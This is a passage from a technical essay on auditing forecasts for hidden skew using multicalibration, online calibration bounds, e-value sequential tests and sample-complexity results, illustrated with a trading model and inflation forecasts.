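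The overall score is the largest D/σ in any group, multiplied by the σ of the whole population. For the trading model this is about 4.6 × 0.0016 = 0.007. The largest ratio also rises by chance as the number of groups grows, which the section on data discusses.

The program from Guy and colleagues can also generate groups at random. It picks a feature, splits the cases at the median of that feature's distinct values, keeps one side, and repeats until about ten cases remain, recording every group along the way. This is convenient for measuring miscalibration without a list of groups, but poor for finding one particular skew. With ten features, the chance that the first five splits all keep the smaller companies is (1/20)⁵, or one in 3.2 million. If the auditor supplies company size as the only feature, the chance is one in 32.

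### How far the forecasts are from multicalibrated ones

An auditor might also want to know how far the forecasts are from perfect multicalibration. Derhake, Devic and colleagues, in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, define the distance to multicalibration as the average absolute change needed to reach the nearest perfectly multicalibrated predictor. They prove that no finite sample is enough to estimate it in general.

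The proof needs only three kinds of case, such as three equally common kinds of stock. The family contains two groups, small caps and energy stocks, and the predictor gives every stock a forecast of 0.5.

| Kind of stock | Groups | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Small caps outside energy | Small caps | 0.8 |
| Small-cap energy | Small caps, energy | 0.2 |
| Larger energy companies | Energy | 0.8 + α |

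If α is zero, the true probabilities average 0.5 in both groups, so the forecasts are perfectly multicalibrated and the distance is zero.

If α is at all above zero, the average for energy stocks is no longer 0.5. Calibration on energy stocks would allow a forecast of 0.5 + α/2 for all of them, but calibration on small caps allows only 0.5 or 0.2 for small-cap energy stocks. The only forecast for those stocks that meets both conditions is 0.2, and the other two kinds must then also get their true probabilities. The distance therefore jumps from zero to more than 0.3. α could be too small to distinguish from zero, however many outcomes the auditor collects.

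The usual multicalibration error doesn't have this problem, because it changes only slightly when α does. But forecasts with a tiny multicalibration error may still need a large repair to become perfect.

Derhake and colleagues propose two substitutes. The first is the largest distance that can result from changing the true probabilities slightly, in the limit as the allowed change shrinks to zero. This removes the jump, so the example gets a distance of 0.3 even when α is zero. The second is the distance to the nearest predictor that is calibrated on every group and every overlap between groups. In the example, small-cap energy stocks become a group of their own and need a forecast of 0.2, so the distance is again 0.3. They prove that the two substitutes are equal if every case belongs to at least one group.

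The version that includes overlaps between classes would detect the opposite skews on small-cap energy stocks that multicalibration on the separate classes missed. For that trading model, the distance is about 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points per forecast.

The problem is difficult because k overlapping groups can divide the cases into as many as 2ᵏ separate cells. In the worst case, an auditor needs a number of samples exponential in k even to distinguish a distance of zero from a distance of 0.5. The problem is manageable with few groups and no tiny cells, though the proven bound is loose. For 33 combinations of sector and size, each with at least 1% of cases, and an error parameter of 0.01, the bound exceeds a trillion cases, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

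### Correcting forecasts without finding the fault

Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, a forecaster can alter a model on some subsets that no efficient test can find. MCGrad and similar methods correct only the errors that their search finds, so they may not fix the model's errors on such a subset.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose correcting a model's outputs without first locating the fault. Their approach relies on regularity in the true answers, which a dishonest forecaster does not control. In the simplest case, the true probability is a linear function of the features. For any change r to the features of a case x,

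p*(x) = ½ · [p*(x + r) + p*(x − r)]

A client who wants a forecast for x can therefore choose r at random, query the model about x + r and x − r, and average the two answers. The client repeats this with new values of r and takes the median, without needing the model's code or a list of the altered cases. If the model is accurate except on a scattered 2% of the cases the client might query, at most 4% of the pairs contain an altered forecast, and the median of 25 such averages is almost certain to be correct.

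The main limitation is that Goldwasser and colleagues' results assume the truth is a linear function, a polynomial or one of certain other regular functions, and there is little reason to expect asset prices to follow any of these closely. If the operator's small caps really did win five points more often than a linear rule predicts, the correction could remove that difference.

It also works best on narrow, scattered alterations. If the model overstates every small cap by five points and the changes r are small, nearly all the queries about a small cap will concern other small caps, and their median will also be five points too high. Larger changes would take the queries outside the group, but they require the linear rule to hold over a wider range. They also produce more invented companies unlike any in the training data, and even an unaltered model may forecast those poorly.

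## Do these tests catch skew confined to a time window?

In its original batch form, multicalibration can miss a skew that lasts only a few weeks, because it pools forecasts from all dates. An opposite skew at another time cancels the first. The test can separate the two periods only if the group family includes groups defined by date.

### How two months cancel

Suppose the trading model's operator owns small caps in March, sells them, and has shorted them by April.

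| Small caps | Forecasts | True probability | Forecast | Skew, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issued in March | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +5 |
| Issued in April | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.60 | −5 |
| Both months | 2,000 | 0.60 on average | 0.60 | 0 |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated on small caps. If the family also contains "small caps in March", that group has a bias of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and a test with a tolerance below 0.0005 catches it.

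The same thing can happen to a forecaster with no stake in the outcome. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) describe a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year of daily forecasts. If the model's bias changes direction halfway through, the forecasts can look unbiased over the full year. If she looks after six months and sees a strong bias, an ordinary significance test is no longer valid, because the data influenced her decision to stop. She could plan to test shorter periods separately, but she would have to guess in advance when the bias might change.

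Batch theory also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. Its guarantees can cover a recurring date group such as "forecasts issued in the last week of a quarter". But they don't cover "March 2026" for a predictor trained before that month, because its training data contains no cases from the group. An auditor can still test calibration on the group afterwards.

### Forecasting against any sequence

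Online multicalibration drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Online Multivalid Learning*, describe it as a game with T rounds. In each round:

1. An adversary, which stands for the world at its worst, chooses a case and the probability of the event.
2. The forecaster sees the features of the case and draws a forecast at random from a distribution of its choice.
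3. The forecaster learns the outcome.

The adversary may know the forecaster's method and all past results, but not the random draw. Without that randomness, the adversary could predict each forecast exactly. It could then make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 1/2 and prevent it otherwise, so every forecast would be off by at least 50 percentage points.

The method of Gupta and colleagues keeps a running total V of outcome minus forecast for every group and every forecast bucket. It combines these totals into a single number,

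L = Σ [ exp(ηV) + exp(−ηV) ]

where η is a small positive constant. L is large if any total is far from zero in either direction, so the forecaster tries to keep L small.

If the forecaster knew the probability of the next event, it could forecast that probability. Each total would then be roughly as likely to improve as to worsen, and L would grow on average by a factor of at most 1 + 2η². The forecaster doesn't know the probability, but the minimax theorem, a classic result about two-player games, implies that a player who moves first and randomizes can do as well as one who moves second. Some randomized forecast therefore keeps the average growth of L just as small, apart from a negligible rounding error, whatever the adversary does.

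With |G| groups and n buckets, L starts at 2|G|n. After T rounds it averages at most about 2|G|n · exp(2η²T). Since exp(η|V|) never exceeds L, taking logarithms and choosing the best η gives an expected limit of

max |V| / T ≤ 2 √( 2 ln(2|G|n) / T )

For 250,000 forecasts, 1,000 groups and 20 buckets, this is about 0.018.

For each bucket, the forecaster adds up exp(ηV) − exp(−ηV) over the groups that contain the new case. A positive sum means the bucket's past forecasts have been too low for such cases. If all the sums are positive, the forecast is 1, and if all are negative, it is 0. Otherwise, two neighboring buckets have sums of opposite sign (or one sum is zero), and the forecaster picks at random between two nearly identical values on either side of their boundary.

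The date can be one of the features that define a group. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov et al., 2023) also lets group membership depend on the whole history, so a group could be "small-cap stocks in the week after the model's worst day".

Using every time window as a group is impractical, because 250,000 forecasts have about 31 billion contiguous windows and the method takes time proportional to the number of groups containing each forecast. A smaller family consists of the whole period, its halves, its quarters and so on, which puts each forecast in only about 19 groups. Every window contains one of these blocks at least a quarter as long as itself. Gupta and colleagues show that the logarithm in their bound can then depend on the number of groups per forecast instead of the total number of groups.

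### How much error the guarantee allows

The bound above limits only the error in the worst bucket, so forecasts with a skew spread over many buckets can still satisfy it. The stricter ECE version limits a group's total error, the sum of |V| over all forecast values (not divided by T here).

According to Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla (2025), in *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ₁-Multicalibration*, converting the per-bucket bound into a limit on this sum gives a total error of order T^(3/4). They and Noarov and colleagues separately improved the rate to about

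T^(2/3) · √(log |G|)

The exponent comes from balancing two errors. A forecaster who knows every true probability and rounds it to one of m evenly spaced values adds a rounding error of up to about T/m. If the forecaster uses each value T/m times, chance adds about √(T/m) per value, or √(mT) in total. The two errors are equal when m = T^(1/3), and each is then T^(2/3). For T = 250,000, that means 63 values, each used about 4,000 times.

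Collina and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, proved that no method can guarantee a better rate, apart from logarithmic factors. In their artificial world, the true probability cycles through about T^(1/3) values between 1/4 and 3/4, and the forecaster sees it before each forecast. Three groups are enough for the proof:

- forecasts that are too high by at least a small margin η
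- forecasts that are too low by at least η
- forecasts within η of the truth

A forecaster can normally reduce its measured error by making deliberate mistakes. If events have happened too often at forecast 0.60, it can forecast 0.60 for a few cases whose true probability is lower, which brings the frequency back down. The first two groups prevent this because the deliberate errors in each group have the same sign and add up to at least η per forecast. If the forecaster reports the true probabilities, random variation in the third group accumulates to about √(mT). With η set to about √(m/T), both strategies lead to an error of order T^(2/3).

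Unlike membership in these groups, membership in a date window does not depend on the forecast. Collina and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for groups that depend only on features, using a family whose size grows like (log T)³. A small, fixed set of such groups can be easier. With twelve calendar months, for example, a forecaster can run a separate calibration method in each month. The best possible rate for ordinary calibration is somewhere between T^0.544 and slightly less than T^(2/3).

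The lower bound also affects how low a total error an auditor can demand. In a world with 63 equally common true probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, a forecaster who always announced the true probability would typically have a total error of about 1,500 after 250,000 forecasts. A skew of five percentage points over 30,000 forecasts would add the same amount. An auditor who rejected every forecaster with a total error above 1,000 would therefore reject honest ones.

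### What the rate means for a year of forecasts

If the trading model issues 1,000 forecasts on each of 250 trading days, T is 250,000 and T^(2/3) is about 3,970. Each forecast skewed by five points adds 0.05 to the total error. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the skew must last for about 3,970/0.05 ≈ 79,000 forecasts, or almost four months of trading, before it breaks the guarantee.

With 1,000 groups, √(ln |G|) is about 2.6, which raises the figure to about 209,000 forecasts, or ten months' worth. With all 31 billion windows, the figure is more than a whole year of forecasts.

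Markets are rarely as difficult as the worst case, and two papers from 2026 give methods whose guarantees improve when conditions are stable. The method in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single bucket covering all forecasts from 0 to 1, and splits a bucket in two once the forecaster has used it so often that its width causes more error than chance does. In a stable market, few buckets far from the true probability are used enough to split, so chance errors accumulate in fewer places. The method also starts a new tally in every round, which lets it limit the bias over any unbroken stretch of time while a bucket is in use.

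Without groups, if the true probability stays constant within each of J periods, the total error is of order √(JT), even if the forecaster doesn't know when the periods begin. In *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) measure instability by C, the sum of the distances between each round's true probability and the median one. Their bound is √T + (TC)^(1/3). After reading each other's work, the two teams found that either approach can give both bounds.

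The table applies the rates to 250,000 forecasts, again without constants and logarithms. It assumes that no opposite skew offsets the error.

| Conditions | Rate | Total error allowed | Forecasts a five-point skew could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | T^(2/3) | 4,000 | 79,000 |
| Twelve stable periods | √(12T) | 1,700 | 35,000 |
| True probability one point from its median on average | √T + (TC)^(1/3) | 1,400 | 27,000 |
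| Completely stable | √T | 500 | 10,000 |

Even with twelve stable months, a five-point skew lasting one month (about 21,000 forecasts) would not violate the guarantee. With more than 63 stable periods, the rate for stable periods is no better than the worst-case rate.

True probabilities change from one stock to the next, so a bound that requires constant probabilities doesn't suit a trading model. Huang and colleagues' multicalibration version lets the probabilities change in every round, as long as the features predict the changes and the groups can express them. For example, a family containing the groups "risk level at least 2", "risk level at least 3" and so on can handle a market in which the probability depends on a stock's risk level.

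Forecasts with more than two outcomes are harder. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026), by the same four researchers, gives a worst-case rate of T^(n/(n+1)) for n outcomes. For "up", "down" and "unchanged", this allows a total error of about 11,000 in the example. With ten outcomes it allows about 81,000, or almost a third per forecast. The method does much better if the true probabilities vary in only a few independent ways.

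A client who corrects the operator's forecasts can run any of these methods and include the operator's forecast as a feature. To the client, an operator who starts skewing forecasts in March and stops in April looks much like a market whose conditions changed twice.

### Testing one record directly

An auditor who already has the outcomes needs far fewer than 79,000 forecasts. The simplest approach is to compute the average skew in every contiguous window and flag each window where it is too large to be chance.

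With 31.25 billion windows, the auditor needs a very strict threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each window may have a false alarm probability of only 0.05/(3.125 × 10¹⁰) = 1.6 × 10⁻¹². For a two-sided test, this corresponds to a gap of 7.07 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of exceeding the threshold, the true skew must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. For a skew δ and true probabilities near p, the window must therefore contain

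n = (7.07 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / δ²

forecasts. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is about 6,300, or just over six trading days.

| Windows tested | Number of windows | Threshold, in standard errors | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window, named in advance | 1 | 1.96 | 785 |
| Windows made up of whole trading days | 31,375 | 4.80 | 3,200 |
| All contiguous windows | 31.25 billion | 7.07 | 6,300 |

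Searching billions of windows therefore requires only eight times as many forecasts. This is a slight overestimate, because overlapping windows give similar results and do not need to count as separate tests.

This calculation is far too optimistic because it treats outcomes as independent. If outcomes on the same day have a pairwise correlation of just 0.01, the variance of a day's average is about 11 times larger, since 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99. The auditor would then need about 69,000 forecasts to find a skew among all windows, which is not much better than the guarantee. A client who wants to catch short skews should therefore look for outcomes that do not move together, for example by measuring each stock against its sector.

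The calculation also assumes that the skew affects every forecast in the window. Small caps make up only 2% of the trading model's forecasts, or about 5,000 a year, so a search over all windows would probably miss a five-point skew confined to them.

The 79,000 and the 6,300 differ partly because the guarantee and the test serve different purposes. The guarantee holds for any sequence, including one that an adversary designs to defeat the forecaster. An auditor uses the test to check whether one finished record is plausible if the forecasts were the true probabilities, and under that assumption the auditor knows how much the outcomes should vary. A forecaster who runs an online method can meet the guarantee and still fail the test, for instance in the first weeks after a market shift.

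The two figures also measure different errors. The guarantee sums the errors at each forecast value, including the chance error at each, whereas the test averages over the whole window and so misses skews that cancel within it. Noarov and colleagues prove a guarantee for averages that is much closer to the test. In a group that occurs n times, it allows a total error of roughly √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. A five-point skew adds up to more than √n after 400 forecasts, although the logarithmic factor for covering billions of windows would raise this to thousands.

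### Checking as often as one likes

The window test requires a finished record. An auditor who repeats an ordinary test every day will eventually see a false alarm. Arnold and colleagues avoid this problem with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the forecasts are correct.

An auditor can test forecasts by betting against them at the odds they imply, starting with 1 unit of money. If the forecasts are correct, no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the auditor's capital reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the betting continues. The auditor can therefore check the capital after every forecast and reject the forecaster as soon as it reaches 100.

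Suppose the model forecasts 0.60 for small caps and the auditor suspects the true probability is 0.55. The auditor multiplies the capital by 0.55/0.60 = 0.917 after each win and by 0.45/0.40 = 1.125 after each loss. If the forecast is correct, the average multiplier is 0.60 × 0.917 + 0.40 × 1.125 = 1.

| Forecast | Outcome | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | Win | 0.917 | 1.031 |
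| 3 | Loss | 1.125 | 1.160 |
| 4 | Loss | 1.125 | 1.305 |
| 5 | Win | 0.917 | 1.196 |

Five forecasts are too few to establish skew. If the auditor's suspicion is right, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.005 per forecast, so the capital typically takes about 900 forecasts to reach 100.

In the example with opposite skews in March and April, the auditor's capital would typically be about 170 after the 1,000 March forecasts. It would then fall almost to zero in April, because the auditor would be betting in the wrong direction. An auditor who watched throughout would have rejected the forecasts in March. An auditor who arrived in May could still use the highest value the capital had reached, because Ville's inequality applies to the entire path.

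An auditor who doesn't know when a skew will start or which direction it will take can split the money equally among the 24 combinations of starting month and direction. The test remains valid because an average of e-values is also an e-value. One of these bets must multiply its stake by 2,400 to guarantee a total of 100 times the starting money, which typically takes about 1,500 forecasts instead of 900.

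Multiplying the results is valid only if each bet is fair given everything that came before. Bets on forecasts issued at the same moment fail this condition if the outcomes move together. Bets on daily forecasts of weekly returns also fail it, because the weeks overlap. For overlapping forecasts, Arnold and colleagues split the series into interleaved sequences (every fifth trading day, for weekly returns), bet on each separately, and average the results, which makes the test less powerful.

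### Inflation forecasts from 1986 to 2025

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied e-values to nine forecasting models for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The models assign probabilities to a full range of inflation rates. If their forecasts are calibrated, inflation falls below the forecast's 10% point in 10% of months, for example. The paper compares the e-values with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test that evaluates the whole period at once.

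The two methods often disagreed. One of the models was a dynamic factor model, which summarizes many economic series in a few common trends. For its 470 one-month forecasts for the United States, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.97, which is no evidence of a problem. But the e-value reached about 10,000 in the 1990s, when the model's forecast ranges were too wide. The ranges were too narrow in the early 2000s, and the two errors largely canceled over the full period. For the euro area, the same model's e-value stayed near 1 for years, then began rising in late 2022 and reached about 10 million, while the standard test gave a p-value of 0.815.

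The US results also show a weakness of the method. Grob and colleagues based each bet on past errors, so when the ranges became too narrow, they were still betting that the ranges were too wide. The e-value fell even though the forecasts were miscalibrated, so a falling e-value is not evidence that a forecaster has improved. In some cases, especially with longer forecast horizons, the standard test found miscalibration that the e-values did not detect.

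### A skewed forecaster or a surprised one?

Many of the failures that Grob and colleagues found occurred in the same periods. Several US models did badly in the 2008–2009 financial crisis, and most euro area models did badly when inflation surged after the pandemic. These forecasts failed because they had not adjusted to changed conditions, not because of any incentive to skew them.

A test on a single forecaster cannot distinguish such a surprise from a deliberate skew, just as a single housing collapse made the credit ratings hard to judge. Comparing forecasters over the same window helps. Suppose the operator's model and several independent models all forecast the same small caps in March, and half the stocks beat their benchmark.

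| | Average forecast | Frequency | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's model | 0.60 | 0.50 | +10 |
| Independent models | 0.56 | 0.50 | +6 |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0 | +4 |

A surprise that affected everyone could explain six of the ten points. The other four are the difference between the two forecasts, and bad luck in March cannot explain them because both forecasters faced the same outcomes. The auditor should check how far apart the forecasts usually are. If the operator's model is normally one point above the others, three points are left to explain.

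This leftover difference still does not prove a skew. In the euro area, models with no stake failed to very different degrees in the same period. The e-values of several Bayesian models grew extremely fast during the surge of 2021–2022, while the e-value of the distributional random forest, a machine learning model, stayed below 1 most of the time. Most of these failures also came from overconfidence rather than from forecasts that were too high or too low. Honest forecasters are likely to disagree most in a crisis, so an operator who waits for a crisis has more room to shade its forecasts.

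A sharper test compares stocks the operator owns with similar stocks it does not own. A market shift should affect both groups alike. If the gap between the operator's model and the others is four points for the stocks it owns and zero for the similar stocks it does not own, a market shift is a poor explanation. The operator might still have chosen its stocks because its model was unintentionally too optimistic about them. To check this, the auditor can look at whether the gap appeared before or after the operator bought them.

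Comparing a forecaster with others fails to catch skew when the others share the same interest. If every large bank that publishes forecasts owns the same stocks, their forecasts may all be too high at the same time, and the skew will look like the effect of something nobody could have foreseen.

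## How much data do the guarantees need?

Testing existing forecasts takes much less data than learning a multicalibrated predictor. With seven months of the trading model's forecasts, an auditor running 10,000 tests would probably detect the five-point skew on small caps. Learning a predictor with a guaranteed multicalibration error below that skew could take on the order of a billion forecasts, or 4,000 years of the model's output. Both figures assume that outcomes are independent, which is rarely true in markets.

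### Testing one group or ten thousand

An auditor who names one group in advance needs about 785 forecasts in that group, the same number as for a single time window. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a five-point skew and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Small caps make up 2% of the forecasts, so collecting 785 of them takes about 39,000 forecasts overall, or 39 trading days at 1,000 forecasts a day.

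An auditor who doesn't know where to look might test 1,000 groups in ten forecast buckets each. Dividing the 5% among these 10,000 tests, as in the search over time windows, raises the threshold from 1.96 to 4.56 standard errors. The formula used for the windows then gives

n = (4.56 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 2,900

forecasts in the group.

| Tests | Threshold, in standard errors | Five-point skew: forecasts in the group | Forecasts overall, at 2% mass | One-point skew: forecasts in the group | Forecasts overall, at 2% mass |
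|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 785 | 39,000 | 19,600 | 980,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.56 | 2,900 | 146,000 | 73,000 | 3.7 million |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 4,000 | 198,000 | 99,000 | 5 million |

The amount of data needed depends far more on the size of the skew than on the number of tests. Going from 10,000 tests to a million increases the data needed by about a third, while detecting a one-point skew takes 25 times as much data as detecting a five-point skew. At 250,000 forecasts a year, an auditor running 10,000 tests would need almost 15 years to detect a one-point skew on small caps. Knowing the operator's positions can reduce 10,000 tests to one, which reduces the data needed by nearly three quarters.

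The 2,000 small-cap forecasts in the original example are not quite enough for 10,000 tests. A five-point gap is 4.47 standard errors, just under the threshold, so the auditor has a 46% chance of detecting it. If the operator spreads the same forecasts evenly over ten buckets, each bucket holds 200 forecasts and the gap in each is 1.4 standard errors. The chance that any bucket crosses the threshold is then below 1%.

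Testing each group's average as well restores nearly even odds, because 1,000 extra tests hardly change the threshold. But averages don't help against an operator who exaggerates in both directions. The auditor can then divide each bucket's gap by its standard error, square the result, and add up the squares within each group. This test ignores the direction of the gaps and counts as one test per group. It would catch a five-point exaggeration spread over ten buckets about one time in five.

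An auditor with a borderline result can also wait for the next 785 small-cap forecasts and test small caps alone on them. This test requires no correction, because the auditor named the group in advance.

### Models chosen on the test data

These calculations assume that the forecaster finalized the model before the test outcomes arrived. If somebody chose the model because it looked well calibrated on those outcomes, its measured error will tend to be too low.

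Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, prove bounds that hold for every candidate model at once. They consider each combination of a group and a forecast bucket, provided that the group has mass at least γ and the bucket contains at least a fraction ψ of the group. With G groups, H candidate models and buckets of width λ, the measured calibration error in every such combination is within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of cases is at least

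(8 / (ε²γψ)) × ln(8GH / (δλ))

Here ε applies in full within each combination, however small the group. It takes 1/(γψ) cases on average to get one in the smallest combination, and an accurate estimate there requires on the order of 1/ε² cases from that combination. Shabat and colleagues also prove that no method can work with fewer than 1/(ε²γψ) cases, apart from the constant and the logarithm.

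With 1,000 groups, ten buckets, γ = 0.02, ψ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 23 million forecasts for a single model and about twice that, 45 million, for a choice among a million models. The bound is loose. For one fixed model and a bucket holding a tenth of the small caps, the direct calculation gives 2,900/0.002, or about 1.5 million.

Measured error can closely match true error even when both are large. If a forecaster's million candidate models are all badly calibrated on small caps, the bound ensures only that the data will show it.

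Even with enough data, estimating a given predictor's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated predictor, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026).

### From 1/ε⁷ to 1/ε³

Learning means producing a predictor whose multicalibration error is probably at most ε, whatever the true probabilities are. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* compares earlier methods by converting their guarantees to expected calibration error (ECE) weighted by group mass.

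The bound for the original 2018 algorithm is about 1/ε⁷ cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved a bound proportional to 1/(α^(11/2) γ^(3/2)), where α is the tolerance within groups and γ is the smallest group mass. Under the weighted measure, groups with mass below ε pass automatically, so α and γ can both be about ε, and the exponents add up to 7.

Gupta and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε⁴ by converting their online method to the batch setting. The learner processes the cases one at a time and saves the forecasting rule it used at each step. For a new case, it picks one of the saved rules at random. The online method's total error over T cases is of order T^(3/4), or 1/T^(1/4) per case, which falls to ε after about 1/ε⁴ cases. The per-bucket guarantee of Haghtalab and colleagues needs only about 1/ε² cases for a fixed number of buckets, but it also converts to 1/ε⁴.

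The next improvement came from the online method in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, which limits each bucket's accumulated error more tightly, to about the square root of the number of times the forecaster used that bucket. This lowers the total error to the order of T^(2/3) given earlier, or 1/T^(1/3) per case, which equals ε when T = 1/ε³.

### Why no method can beat 1/ε³

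In April 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proved that 1/ε³ is the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof constructs a case in which a multicalibrated predictor would reveal hidden information that takes a lot of data to learn.

1. Take m equally common kinds of case, where m is about 1/ε (ignoring a logarithm). Their true probabilities rise like a staircase. Every odd-numbered step has a known height. Every even-numbered step is either level with the step before it or higher by a small amount proportional to 1/m, depending on a hidden bit.
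2. Allow only patterns of hidden bits that differ from one another in at least an eighth of the bits. The number of such patterns still grows exponentially with m.
3. Choose groups that can be combined to approximate any split of the staircase into a lower and an upper part. About (log m)⁴ groups are enough. Because the true probabilities never fall, any forecast value is too high for the kinds below some point and too low for those above it. The groups can therefore detect every error, and a predictor with multicalibration error ε must be within about ε log m of the true probabilities on average.
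4. Forecasts that accurate identify the hidden pattern, because any two patterns produce staircases that are further apart than that.
5. Each outcome carries very little information about the pattern, on the order of 1/m², since a 30% chance and a slightly higher one produce almost the same outcomes. Picking out one of exponentially many patterns takes information on the order of m. The learner therefore needs about m³ cases.

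A rough count gives the same answer. There are m kinds of case, and detecting a difference of 1/m in one kind takes about m² outcomes.

Apart from the hidden bits, this world is quite ordinary. For example, a stock's chance of beating its benchmark might well rise steadily with a single feature.

### When less data is enough

The lower bound applies only if the number of groups grows, though slowly, as the tolerance shrinks. A fixed set of k groups divides the cases into at most 2ᵏ cells, according to which groups each case belongs to. A learner can forecast the average outcome in each cell, which takes about 2ᵏ/ε² cases. At ε = 0.001, this is less than 1/ε³ only for nine groups or fewer, if they overlap in every possible way. Groups that overlap less produce fewer cells. For example, eleven sectors and three company sizes make only 33 cells, so about 33 million cases would be enough. The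 resulting predictor would be calibrated, but it would ignore everything about a stock except its sector and size.

Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, prove that about (log A)/ε² cases are enough for a list of A OI tests, each of which may use the case and its forecast. The earlier bound by Dwork and colleagues was proportional to 1/ε⁴.

The difference between 1/ε² and 1/ε³ comes from the way ECE adds up errors. A sum of absolute values equals the largest sum obtainable by giving each term a plus or a minus sign. Limiting a group's ECE therefore means passing a separate test for every pattern of signs across the forecast values. With about 1/ε forecast values there are 2^(1/ε) patterns per group, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to 1/ε. For G groups, the number of cases is about

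(1/ε + log G) / ε²

At ε = 0.001 the first term is 1,000, while a million groups add only 14. Nearly all the data is needed to rule out odd combinations of errors, such as forecasts that are too high at 0.31, too low at 0.32 and too high at 0.33.

An operator has little use for most of these combinations. An operator who wants to promote small caps needs forecasts that are too high throughout, and one who wants more trading needs forecasts that are too high above one half and too low below it. A client could list a few such patterns for each of several thousand groups. With 10,000 tests in total, log A is about 9, so ε = 0.001 requires around 9 million cases instead of a billion.

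Changing the error measure can have a similar effect. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* also covers a squared version, which divides the squared bias at each forecast value by the share of all cases with that forecast. Learning to a tolerance of ε in this measure takes about 1/ε^(3/2) cases. If only the 2,000 small caps had a forecast of 0.60, their squared error would be 0.001²/0.02 = 0.00005, and ruling it out would take about 2.8 million cases. But the operator can reduce this error by giving other assets the same forecast. With 18,000 others also at 0.60, the squared error falls to 0.000005 and the requirement rises to 89 million cases.

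*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, November 2026) studies a guarantee between multiaccuracy and multicalibration, which requires calibration over all cases together and correct averages within each group. This takes about 1/ε^(5/2) + (log G)/ε² cases. The guarantee would catch small-cap forecasts that are all too high, but it can miss exaggerated ones if the operator offsets their errors with other assets at the same forecast values.

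### Fixed and randomized forecasts

A predictor that picks one of its saved rules at random can give two identical stocks different forecasts, which makes the predictor harder to audit. Until June 2026, the best known rate for a predictor without this randomness was about 1/ε⁶. Noarov and Roth reduced this to 1/ε³.

Their example shows why the learner can't always draw the random numbers once and keep them. Suppose there are two equally common cases, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. In the first case, a predictor forecasts 1/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 2/3. In the second, it forecasts 2/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 1/3. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens a third of the time when the forecast is 1/3 and two thirds of the time when it is 2/3. But if the learner fixes one of these two forecasts for each case,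 the ECE is at least 1/6.

The problem arises only when a few exact records make up much of the data. With many rare records, the errors from fixing the draws average out. Noarov and Roth therefore split the data into three parts:

- The first part provides a range for the true probability of each record, which is narrow for records that occur often and runs from 0 to 1 for those seen at most once.
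- The second trains a randomized predictor that may only use forecasts in or near these ranges.
- The third divides the records not yet seen into small cells. The learner then makes one random draw for each cell and each record already seen, and keeps it permanently.

The exact features of a stock in a given week almost never recur, so the simpler approach of fixing every draw in advance would probably have done little harm in a trading model.

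For calibrated multiaccuracy, however, Lu and colleagues proved that predictors without randomness need more data than randomized ones, about 1/ε^(8/3) cases multiplied by the cube root of log G, unless the family of groups is extremely large.

### Forecasts of spread and tail risk

Trading firms also forecast how widely returns will vary and how bad the worst losses will be. Calibrating these forecasts can take far more data, because each has to be made together with related forecasts.

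Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) give an example with variance in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*. Suppose one asset always returns 1% and another always returns 2%. Each has zero variance, so a forecaster who predicts only variance must forecast zero for both. But the two assets' returns taken together have a variance of 0.25, so no variance forecast can be calibrated both on each asset and on the pair. Forecasting the mean as well solves the problem, because the two assets then receive different forecasts.

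For k linked quantities, about 1/ε^(k+2) cases are necessary and sufficient, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The forecasts now form a grid with about 1/ε values in each of k directions, and each grid point still requires about 1/ε² cases. A quantile of losses and the average loss beyond it, a common pair of risk measures, therefore require about 1/ε⁴ cases, while mean, variance and skewness together require about 1/ε⁵.

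The table compares the rates without constants or logarithms.

| Guarantee | Rate | Cases at ε = 0.01 | Cases at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finite list of OI tests, or a fixed small number of groups | 1/ε² | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized | 1/ε^(5/2) | 100,000 | 32 million |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, not randomized | 1/ε^(8/3) | 215,000 | 100 million |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1 million | 1 billion |
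| Two linked quantities | 1/ε⁴ | 100 million | 1 trillion |
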